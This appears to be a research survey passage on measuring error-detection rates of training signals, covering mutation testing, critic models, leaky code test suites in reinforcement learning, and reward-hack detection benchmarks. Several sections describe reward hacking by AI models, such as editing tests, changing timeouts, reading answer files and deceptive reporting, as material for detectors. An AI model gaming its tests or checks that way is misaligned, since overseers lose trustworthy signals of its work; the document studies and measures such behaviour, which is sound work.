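The example is extreme, but its proportion of useful mutants is realistic. In data on real faults, Titcheu Chekam and colleagues found that only 2% of the mutants that tests could catch led to tests that revealed the fault. Removing redundant mutants raised the share to 17%. They also cite earlier findings that test suites find significantly more faults only once their mutation scores are high, so raising a score from 50% to 60% may achieve very little.

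Just and colleagues tested for correlation as well as coupling. They used tools to generate 35,141 test suites and compared the suites that detected a given fault with those that did not. The mutation score had a statistically significant correlation with fault detection, stronger than that of statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests run. But their pool mixed suites of very different sizes. The average suite had 68 tests with one tool, about 6,900 with another and almost 48,000 with a third. A bigger suite will usually catch more mutants and more faults simply because it runs more tests, so differences in size can create a correlation by themselves. (Size is no guarantee, however. The third tool, which only tries to make programs crash, exposed the real fault with 0.6% of its enormous suites.)

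Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found only weak correlations between mutation score and real fault detection after controlling for test suite size. They also found that the suites with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. Raising the score therefore improves a test suite on average, but the score is a poor guide to which of two ordinary suites will catch a particular bug.

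A mutation score is worth computing only if it adds information beyond the number of tests. Size is a real advantage, and a developer choosing between 20 tests and 2,000 has no reason to adjust for it, but that developer could count the tests without running any mutants.

The choice between mutants and real faults can also affect comparisons between methods. Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, studied eight ways of ordering tests to find faults early. On average, the methods looked about 20% better on mutants than on 357 real faults. With trivial and redundant mutants removed, they looked about 3% worse than on the real faults. The method that ranked first on mutants was not always the best on real faults, and how well the rankings agreed depended on the program.

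How closely mutants must match real faults depends on their use. Coupling is enough for finding holes in a test suite, since each uncaught mutant suggests a test that might be missing. Ranking two suites by their mutation scores requires those scores to correlate with real fault detection. Using one minus the mutation score as the false acceptance rate requires still more, because the two rates must be about equal, as they were for Space. The evidence for coupling is the strongest of the three, but it does not justify the other two uses.

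### Bugs planted by people

A person can plant errors that no mutation operator would produce, but the error set then reflects that person's choices. Canedo, whose tests of an air traffic simulator appeared in the last section, notes that the author of a test often also picks the mutation to try it on, and brings the same blind spots to both. Having different people write the tests and plant the bugs helps, though those planting the bugs still have to decide how hard they should be to find.

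McAleese and colleagues faced this decision at OpenAI while developing CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that wrote comments on faulty code to help human graders. They tested the same critics on two sets of errors, so the experiment is still instructive even though the models are now several generations old.

For the first set, contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle bugs and wrote a description of each one. They had access to a critic model and aimed for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this. The second set consisted of ChatGPT's own mistakes, taken from tasks where a human grader had given the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

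Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 62.8% of the time on ChatGPT's own mistakes. These figures are the share of comparisons in which the model's critique got the better overall rating, not detection rates, so they fall if the model's critiques get worse or the human ones get better.

The people probably got better. McAleese and colleagues explain that the natural mistakes were easier for humans to spot because a human had already caught every one of them. The inserted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average. Most of CriticGPT's training data also came from inserted bugs, so the test on inserted bugs resembled its training much more closely than the test on natural mistakes did.

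This training seems to have narrowed the range of errors CriticGPT reported. A version trained with reinforcement learning alone caught inserted bugs more often than ChatGPT did, but it was less thorough than ChatGPT on natural mistakes. McAleese and colleagues report that this version had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. They also attribute the result to its more cautious critiques and its smaller training budget. It beat a version of ChatGPT with a comparable budget on both kinds of error. The full CriticGPT, which added a search for longer critiques, also beat the ordinary ChatGPT on both.

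The measures differed slightly. For inserted bugs, raters checked whether the critique mentioned the known bug, and for natural mistakes, they checked whether it left out any clear and severe problem. Even so, a developer choosing between ChatGPT and the version without the search could have reached opposite conclusions from the two error sets. The risk is greatest for a judge trained on planted bugs, because testing it on more bugs from the same source will make it look better than it is.

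The natural mistakes were not a fair sample of ChatGPT's errors either, since they included only those a grader had noticed, and graders missed some. OpenAI also ran a critic on answers that graders had called "flawless", most of which were not code. Contractors reviewed the answers in which the critic reported a problem, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

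McAleese and colleagues tried a third kind of error in a smaller experiment. For hard competition problems, they paired a ChatGPT solution that passed the tests with one that failed, and asked contractors to pick the correct one. An early critic did not significantly help them. This research therefore found a large advantage on planted bugs, a moderate one on mistakes that people had noticed, and no measurable one on these failures, although the tasks and critics were not identical.

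With planted bugs, everybody knows what the critic was supposed to find, which is a clear advantage. Contractors comparing two critiques agreed with each other much more often when they had a description of a planted bug than when they were judging ordinary low-rated answers. That makes planted bugs useful for training and for finding weaknesses, even when their detection rate is a poor guide to how often the critic catches natural errors.

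### Counting generated cases

Mutation also works on outputs other than programs. Ray, whose results for jsonschema and math-verify appeared in the first section, used a form of fuzzing, which means running software on many generated inputs to find where it fails. The main experiment covered mathematical answers, small programs and tool calls, which are structured messages asking another program to do something, such as schedule an event. For each type of output, Ray wrote a deliberately faulty checker and a stricter one and ran both on the same altered outputs. The faults were common ones, such as accepting answers that are only close to correct, ignoring unexpected fields or running too few tests.

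| Family | Wrong outputs per run | Correct outputs per run | False acceptance rate, faulty checker | False acceptance rate, stricter checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 80 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 0 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Code | 100 | 0 | 55.7% | 0% |

The rates are averages over ten runs. Ray gives the denominators, which affect how the zeros should be read. The tool-call and code sets contain no correct outputs, so the false rejection rate would be "N/A", as it was for jsonschema, and these sets can't show whether the stricter checkers would accept a correct output.

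Ray also states that a rate of zero applies only to the generated cases, not to all possible outputs. Even if the 120 wrong mathematical answers were a random sample of a policy's wrong answers, catching all of them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false acceptance rate of up to about 2.5%. Ray generated them from templates, so even that limit doesn't apply to a policy. In a smaller experiment with 20 programs, the stricter checker rejected none of the four correct ones. Reporting this as "0%" rather than "0/4" would hide how small the sample is, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 53% for the checker's false rejection rate.

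The faulty checkers' rates depend just as much on the cases. Ray repaired the tool-call checker one step at a time, and the number of wrong outputs it accepted, out of 500, fell from 437 to 374, 187, 124, 62 and finally 0. These are almost exactly seven, six, three, two, one and zero eighths of the total. Ray names eight kinds of alteration for tool calls, so it looks as if each kind supplied an eighth of the cases and the unrepaired checker accepted seven of the eight. If so, its false acceptance rate of about 87% is the share of listed kinds that it accepts. Adding eight kinds that it rejects would have cut the rate to 44%.

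Which repair matters most also depends on how often the policy makes each kind of error. The biggest drop, from 374 to 187, came when the checker began checking the values in each tool call. That step removed about three eighths of the cases, while the others removed about one eighth each. A policy that rarely got the values wrong but often added unexpected fields would gain more from a different repair.

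### What the operators leave out

The choice of operators determines the weights as well as the errors. An ordinary mutation score counts every mutant once, so an operator that applies in more places has more influence on the score. At Google, the operator that removes blocks of statements produced the most mutants, including most of those coupled to real bugs. Operators that swap one variable name for another might imitate more of the remaining bugs, but according to research cited in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, they can easily quadruple the number of mutants. Suppose a test suite catches 90 of 100 mutants, and these operators add 300 more, of which it catches half. The score drops from 90% to 60%, and mistakes with variable names now make up three quarters of its weight.

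The mutants may include or miss an error depending on how the correct program was written. In the list-sorting task from the first section, one possible error was overwriting the caller's list. A correct Python solution can be a single line that returns a sorted copy, and none of the four classes of operator turns that line into one that overwrites the original. Another correct solution copies the list to a variable with the same name, sorts the copy and returns it. Deleting the copying statement then produces the error. A test suite that never checks the caller's list could therefore get a perfect score with the first solution and a lower one with the second. The policy writes its programs from scratch, so it can make this error whichever solution is used to generate the mutants.

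An error that no operator produces has zero weight in a detection rate measured on mutants, however often the policy makes it. Suppose that 60% of a policy's wrong programs contain small slips, which the tests catch 95% of the time, and that the other 40% misread the task in ways the tests never catch. If the mutants resemble the slips, the mutation score will be about 95%, while the detection rate on the policy's own errors is 57%. Making ten times as many mutants with the same operators would make the mutation score more precise but would not reduce the 38-point gap.

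## Failures sampled from models

An evaluator can learn directly what mistakes a policy makes by sampling its outputs. The evaluator draws several outputs for each task in a set, applies the reference judgement, and keeps the wrong ones as the error set. If the outputs come from the policy at its current stage of training, researchers call them on-policy samples.

This error set needs no separate weights, because counting every sampled output once already weights each mistake by how often the policy makes it. For a single prompt x, the sample estimates

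$$D_t = \frac{\sum_{e} \pi_t(e \mid x)\, d(e)}{\sum_{e} \pi_t(e \mid x)}$$

Here π_t(e | x) is the probability that the policy writes e after t training steps, and the sums run over every possible wrong output. This is the weighted formula from the first section, with the policy's probabilities as the weights. These weights apply only to this policy at step t, and training is meant to change them.

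They also depend on how the evaluator draws the sample. Lowering the temperature, a sampling setting in language models, makes the most likely outputs even more likely, so a low-temperature sample overstates the policy's most common mistakes. An evaluator who wants to know what training will reward should use the same temperature as training. Capping the number of wrong outputs per task also changes the weights, because a task that the policy nearly always fails then counts no more than one it fails occasionally. An error that the policy makes once in 10,000 outputs will probably be missing from a sample of 1,000, however much damage it could do.

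### Other models and human contestants

Labelling takes the most work, so evaluators often reuse wrong outputs that others have already judged. Programming contests are an obvious source, since contest sites have judged millions of programs, but human mistakes may not be a good substitute for a model's.

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, scored the same test suites on both. Two of the suites came from older datasets, TACO and CodeContests. The third was their own, HardTests, which adds large inputs and inputs designed to break particular wrong approaches. They sampled ten programs per problem from each of three language models on 1,253 problems, and took ten human submissions per problem on 800 problems. For the reference judgement, they used official tests or the contest site's own verdict. (Submitting programs to a contest site is far too slow for a training signal, but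 it works for labelling an error set.)

They reported precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, averaged over four levels of difficulty.

| Source of programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% | 61.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 84.7% | 93.2% |
| Human contestants | 81.5% | 77.9% | 79.1% |

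HardTests leads TACO by 18 points on the smallest model's programs and trails it by 2 points on the human-written ones. Only comparisons within a row are fair, because every suite in a row judged the same programs. Between rows, precision rises whenever the source writes more correct programs, even if the tests catch no more errors.

Precision can also mislead within a row. If the figures pool all programs at a given level of difficulty, the number of wrong programs accepted for each correct program written is

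$$\text{share of correct programs accepted} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

On the hardest human-written programs, TACO has a precision of 62.2% and accepts 73.8% of the correct programs, so it accepts 45 wrong programs for every 100 correct ones written. HardTests has a slightly higher precision, 64.2%, but it accepts 89.4% of the correct programs and therefore about 50 wrong ones. The same calculation for the 7B model's hardest programs gives about 415 wrong programs accepted by TACO and 75 by HardTests. Compared with TACO, HardTests accepts 11% more wrong human-written programs and 82% fewer wrong model-written ones. Which suite has the higher detection rate therefore depends on who wrote the programs.

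The human programs were written for a different set of problems, which may explain some of the reversal. But the errors also differed. He and colleagues found that 30.0% of the models' wrong programs ran too slowly, compared with 14.9% of the humans'. Exposing a slow program takes large inputs.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on about 5,000 problems, once with each suite as the reward. On 105 problems from a separate benchmark, its single-attempt success rate rose from 38.5% to 39.4% with HardTests and fell to 37.0% with TACO. This is weak evidence, because the two runs differ by fewer than three problems, but it is consistent with the results on model-written programs. A developer who had compared average precision on human-written programs would have picked TACO. HardTests also rejects far fewer correct programs than TACO, whether people or models wrote them, and that alone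 could explain the better training run.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced the CodeContests dataset, reports that extra tests and filtering cut the dataset's false positive rate from 62% to 4%. It treats correct but inefficient programs as a separate category. He and colleagues put these at 46% of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests. Anyone training a model to write efficient code would have to count them as errors.

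In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the CodeContests tests and scored the old and new versions on 1.72 million submissions, all written by humans, using up to 100 correct and 100 wrong programs for each of 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the original tests caught at least 90% of the wrong programs but accepted no more than 10% of the correct ones, so detection rate alone would have ranked these problems among the best in the dataset. Many of the tests used inputs that the problem statement ruled out, and others accepted only one answer where several were valid.

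Wang and colleagues kept the problems on which the new tests accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. On a separate benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on these problems outscored one trained with the original tests by 0.7 points on easy problems, 2.6 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. The gain may have little to do with catching more errors, because the original tests rejected nearly every correct program on many problems.

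*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, reports that its tests accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one in the set its developers collected. That is a high standard for a benchmark, but a new model may still fail in a way that no solution in the set did, and the tests may miss that failure.

### Training against a leaky test suite

Zhang's 2026 study, mentioned in the first section, tracked a policy's own errors from before training through to its end. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data.

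The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A related project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 further tests per task. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 of the tasks, rewarding one for programs that passed the original tests and the other for programs that passed the MBPP+ tests instead. Everything else was the same, and each version ran for 400 steps with five random seeds. Zhang then repeated the experiment with two other models of similar size, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B.

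Before any training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both suites on them. A task's "leakiness" is the share of the programs passing the original tests that fail the extended ones. (The denominator is accepted programs, so leakiness is not a false acceptance rate.)

The audit predicted quite well where training would reward wrong code. Zhang compared each task's leakiness with the share of its rewarded programs that failed the extended tests during training. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.80 in one model and 0.81 and 0.70 in the other two. On the 77 tasks the audit had found leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

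Sixteen samples are too few to show that a task has no leaks. A task scored zero if none of its accepted samples failed the extended tests, and some tasks had only a handful of accepted samples. If a task had four and none failed, its true leakiness could still be as high as 60%. Training draws many more programs, and it revealed leaks in 74 tasks that had scored zero in the audit, although including them barely changed the overall rate.

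In the main experiment, the original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extended ones. The same programs give three different percentages:

| Denominator | Share |
|---|---|
| All programs the policy wrote | 8.8% |
| Programs that earned the reward | about 15% |
| Programs that failed the extended tests | about 18% |

The last two rows follow from Zhang's pass rates. The original tests accepted about 59% of the programs, and about half of all programs failed the extended tests. The 8.8% must be a share of all programs to fit the other figures, although Zhang in one place calls it a share of rewarded programs. The third row is the false acceptance rate, so the original suite detected about 82% of this policy's errors, if the extended tests correctly identify which programs are wrong.

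Programs that failed the extended tests often weren't wrong. Some of the tests rejected correct code, and others used inputs that the task didn't allow or enforced a convention that the task never mentioned. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs under written rules and confirmed that 1,342 of them (47.57%) were wrong. The first version of the rules had put the figure at 68.84%, and it fell as later versions excused more programs. The confirmed share was 45.37% and 62.78% for the other two models.

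The 47.57% is less certain than it would be for 2,821 independent programs, because programs for the same task tend to fail for the same reason. Zhang allowed for this and got a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%, about as wide as 66 independent programs would give. The result also depends on the unit counted, as it did for outputs and failure patterns. The share of truly wrong programs averages 80.8% when every task counts equally. On a typical task, most of the false acceptances were real errors, but tasks with many false acceptances were more likely to have faulty extended tests.

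The leak added 8.37 points to the training reward, but the model finished only 0.20 points behind on 292 unseen tasks. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a gap below 1.5 points, and the one-sided 95% upper limit on the gap was 0.75 points.

The margin was generous, though, because training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on unseen MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, the other benchmark. The experiment cannot rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the gain from training. Zhang also looked separately at the 47 unseen tasks whose original tests were leaky. On these tasks, one model scored 1.60 points higher when trained on the extended tests, but deepseek-coder scored 1.39 points lower, so it is hard to conclude anything from this comparison.

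As a share of rewarded programs, false acceptances stayed flat during training in two of the models and fell slightly in the third. They should have risen if the policies were learning to exploit gaps in the tests. Zhang also sampled the untrained models on 11 groups of persistent false acceptances. In 9 groups, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common before training as after it among programs that wrongly passed the original tests. The incomplete tests seem to have rewarded mistakes that the models already made, without causing new ones.

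This also helps explain why the early audit worked so well. A sample from the untrained model can predict which errors training will reward as long as the policy keeps making the same errors, and these policies did. Zhang extended the experiment to 800 steps for the two smaller models and still found no growth, although a rise of about four points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs. All of these results come from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short exercises, and the longer runs reused the same 250 tasks. Larger models with longer training could behave quite differently.

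### Errors that become harder to catch

A detection rate can fall during training even if the signal stays the same. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 400 are wrong. The tests catch 300 of these and miss the other 100, so the detection rate is 75%. Training then makes the kinds of programs that the tests reject less likely. Later, the policy writes another 1,000 programs, including 100 wrong ones that the tests catch and 100 that they miss. The detection rate has fallen to 50%, although the number of wrong programs that earn the reward hasn't changed. An evaluator should therefore track the number of rewarded errors as well as the rate.

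Rewarded errors can also become more common. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, a score's mistakes tend to average out if the score only ranks outputs produced without access to it. Training, however, searches for outputs that score highly, so a single rare kind of wrongly accepted output can make the score unusable. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that, with planted errors, the signal that started with the lower false acceptance rate could produce the worse policy.

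As a policy improves, its remaining errors may become subtler. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. To compare detection rates fairly, they used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The same pattern held for nearly all the judges and in the other two subjects, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language.

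Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can spot without solving the problem. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that point, so the solution looks sound. A better judge doesn't necessarily help, because GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter judge shrank as the models they judged got stronger. A test suite's result doesn't depend on the written reasoning, so a persuasive explanation can't cause this kind of error.

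Some of the drop could come from correct answers mislabelled as wrong, which lower a signal's measured detection rate when it accepts them. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 2% of problems, so that 20 correct answers in every 1,000 are marked wrong. If a weak model makes 500 real errors, these 20 are about 4% of its apparent errors, but if a strong model makes only 20 real errors, they are half. Zhou and colleagues added a second check to reduce mislabelling, but every model is likely to "fail" a problem with a wrong key, so such problems would tend to stay in the comparison.

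Zhang found a similar pattern in code with two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro. Each judged a mix of correct and incorrect programs, all of which had passed the original MBPP tests. Scores give the chance that the judge would rate a random correct program above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. The two judges scored 0.89 and 0.79 on the small policy's programs, but 0.62 and 0.64 on their own. They did about as badly on each other's programs, which suggests that the stronger models' errors were harder to spot and that leniency toward their own work wasn't the main cause. Zhang treats this result as exploratory because it covers only two judges and one benchmark.

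All these comparisons are between different, finished models. None follows one policy through training. The errors might change less during training, as they did in Zhang's small models, or more, because the policy is learning from the signal that scores it. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all the error rates in their survey came from fixed sets of outputs. They suspect that such measurements understate how often a policy produces errors it can exploit, but note that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

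A developer can sample errors again at intervals during training and keep the earlier error sets. If a judge's detection rate falls on the new errors but not on the old ones, the policy's errors have changed. If it falls on both, the judge has changed, perhaps because someone edited its prompt or switched to a new version of the model. Most of the extra work is labeling, because training produces the outputs anyway.

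### The errors nobody flagged

To reduce labeling, an evaluator may check only the outputs that the signal flags as wrong. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 1,000 outputs, and experts find that 180 of the 200 are wrong. Then 90% of the judge's flags are correct, but its detection rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 100%, because nobody has checked the 800 outputs it accepted.

Checking a random 80 of the 800 accepted outputs is enough for an estimate. If 8 of them are wrong, then about 10% of the 800, or 80 outputs, are wrong. Adding the 180 detected errors gives a total of about 260, so the estimated detection rate is 180/260, or 69%.

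In the weighted formula, each of the 180 flagged errors has a weight of 1, and each of the 8 missed errors has a weight of 10 because it represents ten accepted outputs like it. An evaluator can check suspicious-looking outputs more often than others, as long as each output's weight is one divided by its chance of selection. Picking the suspicious ones and then treating them as a random sample would make the judge look worse than it is.

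The estimate is rough because it depends on eight errors. At 95% confidence, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong could be from about 4% to 19%, which puts the detection rate between 55% and 84%. The experts have already checked every flagged output, so more checking there can't narrow this range.

Using only flagged errors can also make the better judge look worse. Suppose a developer compares this judge with a second one on the 180 errors that the first caught. The first judge automatically scores 100%, and if the second catches 150 of those errors, it scores 83%. But if the second also catches 60 of the 80 errors that the first missed, its true detection rate is 210/260, or 81%, compared with 69% for the first.

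Zhang's audit of rewarded programs has a gap of this kind. It covered all 2,821 false acceptances, but these included only programs that the extended tests had rejected. The audit did not review wrong programs that passed both suites, so it could lower the estimated number of errors but not raise it. A random check of programs that passed both suites would have shown how many wrong programs the audit missed.

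Some developers deliberately audit only the answers that a checker rejects. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) correct a policy's updates for the correct answers that a rule-based checker rejects. To estimate how many there are, they recheck a random share of the rejected answers with a small language model during training and scale up the number of rejections it overturns. If the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the model overturns 12 of a random 60 rejections, the estimate is 120 wrongly rejected answers. If all 400 accepted answers are correct, the false rejection rate is 120 out of 520, or 23%.

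This calculation assumes that all 400 accepted answers are correct. That's reasonable for a checker that rarely accepts a wrong answer, and one of the corrections Cai and colleagues propose needs only the false rejection rate. But the assumption fixes the calculated detection rate at 100%. If 50 of the accepted answers were wrong, the checker would have caught 480 of 530 errors, or 91%, and even rechecking every rejected answer would not reveal the other 50.

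## Lists of error types and the errors missing from them

An evaluator can also build an error set from a list of error types, or error taxonomy. The evaluator collects examples of every type, measures the training signal's detection rate on each type, and averages the rates, so that rare types count as much as common ones. But the average depends on how finely the evaluator divides errors into types, and it leaves out every error that fits no type on the list.

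### Building a list

Some evaluators build a taxonomy from theory, working out how a task could go wrong before they look at any outputs. Others build one from observed failures. They read the failures one at a time, add a type whenever a failure fits none of the existing ones, and stop after a long run without a new type. A theoretical list can include errors that no model has made yet, along with some that no model ever will. The contents of an observed list depend on which models' failures the evaluator read.

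Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, listed types of error before they had examples of them. They studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the signal instead of doing the task. They subdivided an earlier taxonomy and added behaviours that other researchers had reported, which gave them 54 types in 10 broader categories. The types include editing the tests, changing a timeout and flooding the code with comments. They then used Claude Opus 4.5 to generate coding sessions that illustrated the types, along with harmless sessions that looked suspicious. Three software engineers reviewed the sessions and accepted about 81%. The resulting benchmark, TRACE, has 517 sessions, 249 of them harmless.

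Each hacked session in TRACE began with a type from the list, so the dataset is unlikely to contain a hack that nobody had thought of. The engineers also rejected more sessions of types that are matters of opinion, so their review removed some of the harder cases.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets, including TRACE, and sorts the behaviours in them into six types. Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, the paper classifies a program that plays Wordle by reading the answer from a file and then inventing plausible guesses as deception, but its definition of another type, evaluation gaming, includes extracting an answer key. TRACE avoids such choices by allowing several types per session, and about 39% of its cases have more than one.

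### How splitting a type changes the average

If a list has K types and the signal's detection rate on type k is D_k, the average with equal weight per type is

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_k$$

In the weighted formula from the first section, this amounts to giving each error a weight of one divided by the number of errors of its type in the error set.

In the first section, the tests for a sorting function caught 100% of crashes, 90% of wrong orders, 20% of dropped duplicates and none of the programs that overwrote the caller's list. Suppose the evaluator splits one of these types in two, and the tests catch the same percentage of each new type.

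| List | Detection rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original four types | 100%, 90%, 20%, 0% | 52.5% |
| Crashes on empty lists and on long lists listed separately | 100%, 100%, 90%, 20%, 0% | 62% |
| Overwriting the order and overwriting the values listed separately | 100%, 90%, 20%, 0%, 0% | 42% |

The tests and the programs are the same in every row. In general, splitting a type with detection rate r into two types with the same rate changes the average A by (r − A)/(K + 1), so splitting any type that the signal catches more often than average makes the signal look better. An evaluator can do this unintentionally. Crashes come with error messages that make them easy to tell apart, so the evaluator may well divide them more finely than silent errors.

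Averaging within broad categories and then across them would stop the extra crash type from mattering, but somebody still has to choose the categories. Publishing the number of examples and the detection rate for each type is more useful, because readers can then merge or reweight the types.

### Reward-hack detectors, type by type

Quan and colleagues asked language models to identify the hacks in 5,021 transcripts, some of which were clean. The table shows accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, for three of the models. The last row is the unweighted average of the five types.

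| Type | Transcripts | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | 334 | 99.1% | 99.7% | 57.8% |
| Output style gaming | 2,261 | 95.3% | 94.7% | 66.2% |
| Evaluation gaming | 1,976 | 90.5% | 91.7% | 85.6% |
| Environment exploitation | 43 | 72.1% | 67.4% | 79.1% |
| Deception | 407 | 90.9% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| **All transcripts pooled** | **5,021** | **93.1%** | **93.4%** | **75.3%** |
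| **Equal weight per type** | | **89.6%** | **89.1%** | **75.8%** |

Environment exploitation means interfering with the setup around a test, for example by changing a timeout. Its 43 transcripts are less than 1% of the total, so if Qwen had misjudged all of them, its pooled accuracy would have fallen only from 93.1% to 92.5%.

Weighting each error type equally makes a rare type visible, but the ranking can then depend on very few examples. Gemini leads on the pooled figure. Qwen leads when each type counts equally, but its lead comes from getting 31 of the 43 transcripts of the rare type right instead of 29. At 95% confidence, 31 out of 43 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 83%.

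The sixth type on the list, sycophancy, appears only in a separate set of multiple-choice questions, so it has no weight in either average.

Accuracy also combines verdicts on hacks with verdicts on clean work, which can obscure a fall in the detection rate. On TRACE and MALT, two datasets of long sessions with tools, the four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate than on the other datasets, but their detection rates were 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in length, task and mix of types, so tool use may not be the cause.

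Deshpande and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, the best detector, scored 0.45 when it judged TRACE sessions one at a time and 0.63 when it judged them in groups. They call this score the "Detection Rate", but it is a macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hacks and the F1 for harmless sessions. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of a detector's flags that are correct and the share of the cases it should flag that it does flag.

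That makes 0.63 hard to translate into a share of hacks caught. On the full set of 517 sessions, a detector that flags nothing would score 0.33 and one that flags everything would score 0.34, although they catch 0% and 100% of the hacks. A detector that never flags a harmless session would score 0.45 if it caught about 12% of the hacks and 0.63 if it caught about 35%. These figures are only a guide, because the groups contained varying proportions of hacks. The improvement may be real and useful, but a developer couldn't use 63% as the detection rate in the weighted formula.

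The results by type use a different measure, the "Match Rate", which is an F1 score for naming the type of a hack that the model has already detected. It ranged from 0.6 to 0.95 for what Deshpande and colleagues call syntactic hacks, such as editing tests, and from 0.0 to 0.4 for semantic hacks, such as leaking information or misusing tools. A single overall figure would hide this difference. Recognising semantic hacks requires understanding what the user wanted.

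A low Match Rate doesn't necessarily mean that the hacks escaped detection, because a signal can correctly withhold the reward from a session that misused a tool even if it describes the problem as a faulty test. The Match Rates by type are also averages over single sessions, groups of five and groups of ten, so they don't show whether grouping helped with semantic hacks. TRACE's per-type figures are evidence that models struggle to explain certain hacks, but they don't measure how often models miss them.

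### Good-Turing: types seen only once

Every list will be missing some types, but a sample of failures contains evidence about how common those are. Suppose an evaluator sorts 200 of a policy's failures and finds five types that each occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of failures that belong to types not yet seen is

$$\frac{\text{number of types seen once}}{\text{number of failures}} = \frac{5}{200} = 2.5\%$$

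Five of the 200 failures in the sample have a type that no other failure shares. A failure picked at random from the sample therefore has a 2.5% chance of having a type that is missing from the other 199, and the next failure should have about the same chance of having a type that is missing from all 200.

I. J. Good published the method in 1953. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) gives most of the credit to Alan Turing, who developed the method while working to break the Enigma code. Turing had a simple demonstration of why it worked, but Good later forgot the details.

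The estimate assumes that the failures are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the evaluator sorts them consistently. It also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the types, so the 2.5% estimates only what is missing from this list. Merging the five rare types into broader ones would reduce the estimate to zero, and treating every failure as its own type would raise it to 100%.

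It is also imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee, due to McAllester and Ortiz, that with probability at least 1 − γ the estimate from N draws is within

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

of the true share. For 200 failures and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.36, so the guarantee only places the unseen share somewhere between 0% and 39%. The formula has to hold for every possible distribution, and the error will usually be much smaller. Still, guaranteeing an error of at most 2.5 points would take about 41,000 failures.

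Good-Turing estimates how often unseen types occur, not how many there are, so the missing 2.5% could be a single type or several hundred. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses an extended version to estimate how many pieces of knowledge a language model has but has not yet expressed. The estimate is for a stated amount of further sampling, and it never falls as that amount grows. An estimate of the number of missing error types would also need to state how many further failures it covers.

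Good-Turing can fail badly when successive draws depend on each other. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) constructs a sequence in which each item appears several times in a row before another replaces it. Suppose each item appears two or three times, with equal probability, and there are far more possible items than draws. The next item is then new about 40% of the time. But after 200 draws, the Good-Turing estimate of that rate is 1% or less, because at most two items, those at the ends of the sequence, appear only once. An evaluator who samples the same prompt repeatedly and gets the same mistake each time could be misled in this way.

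### The rule of three: a type that never appears

Sometimes an evaluator looks for a particular error, such as code that deletes a user's files, and finds none. If the error has probability p in each independent draw, the chance of seeing none in n draws is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 300 draws without a case, the bound is about 1%.

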